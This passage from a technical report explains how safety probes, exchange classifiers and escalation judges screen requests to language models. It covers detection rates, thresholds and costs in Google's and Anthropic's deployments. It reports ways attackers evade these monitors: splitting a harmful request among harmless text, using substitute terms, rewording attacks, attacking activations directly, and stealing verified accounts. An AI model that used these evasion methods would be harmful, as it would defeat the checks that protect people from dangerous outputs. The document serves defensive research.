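The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations in a validation set triggered an alarm. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The probe reduced the system's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, although this required an additional graphics processor.

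Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had been adapted to Beam. They estimate that the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. This is encouraging, but replaying old attacks doesn't test whether attackers could adapt to the new probe, and some of the harmful text may appear before the probe flags the attack. Language models also labeled all the training data, so the probe may have learned their mistakes.

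*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar probe that tracks the intent of the request, the safety of the reply, and the risk of made-up statements.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported near-perfect detection with reply probes on seven models, but Mitra added a note in November that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported. The paper also makes a theoretical argument that does not depend on those results. If a detector intervenes only when activations look unlike a harmless reference group, it will miss any input whose activations fall inside that group, even if it checks at every token. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it explains why checking more tokens does not by itself stop an adaptive attacker.

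#### The reply in context

A classifier that sees only the reply can also miss harm. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which were designed to block help with weapons of mass destruction, used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model answer in substitute terms that looked harmless without the request. They replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request.

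Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the newer exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The exchange classifier also required about 50% more computation.

Disguising a request can also disadvantage the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They caution that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

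### A second look for uncertain cases

A stronger classifier takes more compute than a probe, so a developer can run it only when the probe is uncertain. The probe then needs two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the stronger classifier, often called a judge.

In the four-request example, with thresholds of −1 and 5, the system blocks request A, which scores 14, and passes B, which scores −10. It sends the harmful request C, at −0.4, and the harmless request D, at −0.3, to the judge. A request with a small margin therefore gets a second check instead of a block, and the person who wrote D experiences only a short delay if the judge decides correctly.

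The two-curve model can be used to estimate the possible gain. Suppose again that a million requests include 100 harmful ones and that Δ = 3. If the probe sends 5.5% of the harmless requests to the judge, it also sends 92 of the 100 harmful ones. If the judge catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it would catch 87 harmful requests and raise 550 false alarms. A single detector with the same number of false alarms would catch about 40.

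This calculation is probably optimistic because the judge receives only the difficult requests, and its error rates on them will be higher than on ordinary traffic. The judge also never receives the eight harmful requests that scored below the lower threshold.

Kramár and colleagues measured the effect with a probe and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

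Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Safety Probes* that sending 35% of cases to a group of judges retained 99% of the judges' AUROC. They measured this before any attack, using a probe and an escalation rate they chose after seeing the test results. They did not measure how many unsafe cases the combined system missed, and that number can be high even when AUROC is high.

#### Eleven tests for a probe

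Li and colleagues at Fujitsu propose eleven tests of what a probe measures. Eight concern prediction, one measures the effect of an attack, and two concern causal claims.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data | Training examples differ in the property of interest |
| Layer | The chosen layer is in the middle or later part of the model, with other layers reported |
| Wording | AUROC falls by less than 0.15 on paraphrases |
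| New harms | AUROC is at least 0.75 on categories left out of training |
| Length | Accounting for length changes the result by at most 0.05 |
| Real conversations | AUROC is at least 0.70 |
| Input only | The probe beats a classifier using input embeddings by at least 0.10 |
| Shuffled labels | The probe is compared with results on randomly reordered labels |
| Attack on activations | Report the fall in AUROC; there is no pass mark |
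| Causal agreement | Three methods of intervening in the model give similar results |
| Specificity | Removing the probe's direction leaves other abilities almost intact |

The thresholds are practical choices without a theoretical basis, but the list covers many of the shortcuts that misled earlier studies. In an audit of four model families, the probes passed five of the eight prediction tests under the conditions tried, and the evidence for the other three was incomplete. The three causal methods gave conflicting results for every family.

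Li and colleagues tested an attack that changed the activations directly to push the scores toward the wrong labels. The AUROC fell to 0.002 or less in all ten cases, so the ranking had almost completely reversed. This result is less serious than it looks because the attacked score, the difference between a harm probe and a refusal probe, had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.70 before the attack. In six of the ten cases it was already below 0.5.

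The attack also required direct access to the activations, which someone typing requests does not have. Like Ermellino and colleagues' experiment, the test shows how easily the scores change, but not whether a reworded request could produce the same change and still get a harmful answer.

#### Predicting the reply

Li and colleagues found that the item numbers in some of their original prompts were correlated with the labels. In a corrected study, they trained a probe to predict from a prompt's activations whether the model's reply would be unsafe. The probe's AUROC was 0.983 on Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 on the other three models. On Llama, it was 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so the probe detected more than harmful subject matter.

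Predicting whether the model will give an unsafe reply could help with the problem Mishra and colleagues identified, that a detector often fails on the requests the model answers. A developer could keep one score for the harmfulness of the request and another for the likelihood of an unsafe reply. Llama refused one harmful request that scored 0.998 for harmfulness and 0.069 for the likelihood of an unsafe reply. If both scores were high, the system could send the request to a judge before the model wrote anything. But if a rewording lowered both scores, the request would still pass.

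### Safeguards in use

Google and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of how they built probes for their own models. Google's account shows how much depends on which errors a defender chooses to avoid. When setting thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, but weighted a false alarm on a borderline cybersecurity question less than half as heavily as a missed attack. This suits most users, but security professionals face more of the false alarms.

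Long prompts were particularly difficult. In one test, prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary computer code. The table compares three probes that combine per-token scores in different ways.

| Score used for the whole prompt | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest values at single tokens | 82.1% | 0% |
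| Highest average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Taking the highest values avoids the dilution that averaging causes, but among 900,000 tokens a few harmless ones are likely to score high by chance. A ten-token average is less sensitive to single tokens and still short enough to detect one harmful passage. The probes differed in other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. Training directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

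The ten-token probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and missed 8.6% of short attacks. When another language model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the probe missed 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks but flagged 14% of the harmless questions. Nearly all the probes and language models missed more than 1% of a collection of published jailbreaks, and the researchers conclude that both are a long way from robust.

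Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic then put a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier, which passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Together with other improvements, this cut the classifier's cost by a factor of 5.4.

In the latest version, a linear probe replaces the smaller model, and the second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier because they tend to make different mistakes. This system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's systems, and none found a method that made the latest one answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

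Whether a defence withstands testing depends on who tests it. A version with two language models withstood testing in Anthropic's bounty programme. Experts outside the programme later found methods that worked across the target questions, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that safeguards also vary widely between companies, though their tests excluded adaptive attacks. They recommend screening the request, the model's reasoning and the reply.

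### Information about the sender

When two people send identical text and receive identical replies, a defender can distinguish them only by information about the sender, such as verified authorization or account history. This information changes the prior probability that a request is harmful, and therefore how high the detector's threshold should be.

In the earlier example, 1 request in 10,000 was harmful and the threshold was 2.33, where about 840 harmless requests had the same score as each harmful one. Suppose that the developer accepts this ratio for every group of users and that the two curves stay the same, with Δ = 3. The threshold for a group is then

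t = Δ/2 + ln(h/840)/Δ

where h is the number of harmless requests for each harmful one in that group. The table applies the formula to three invented groups.

| Sender | Harmful requests | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with earlier violations | 1 in 100 | 0.79 | 99% | 22% |
| Unknown user | 1 in 10,000 | 2.33 | 75% | 1% |
| Verified professional | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.86 | 19% | 0.006% |

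A request that scores 3 would trigger an alarm if it came from an unknown user but not from a verified professional. This helps the employee who investigates an infected server, but it also gives intruders a reason to steal verified accounts. The 22% false-alarm rate for accounts with earlier violations might be acceptable if an alarm led to a second check, but not if it led to a block.

Defenders can also look across an account's history for patterns that no single request shows. Suppose that rewording has reduced the average score of harmful requests to one standard deviation above that of harmless ones, so that a detector catches 9% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. If someone sends 16 such requests and their scores vary independently, their total score is on average four standard deviations above that of 16 harmless requests. A detector that uses the total would catch 95% of these accounts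 at the same false-alarm rate. But if only four of the 16 requests are harmful, the difference shrinks to one standard deviation and the detection rate falls back to 9%.

These figures only illustrate the reasoning. Kramár and colleagues mention user-level strategies as a complement to probes, but studied only request monitoring. A developer would have to measure how much user-level information helps, and how often attackers obtain verified accounts or split their work across several accounts.
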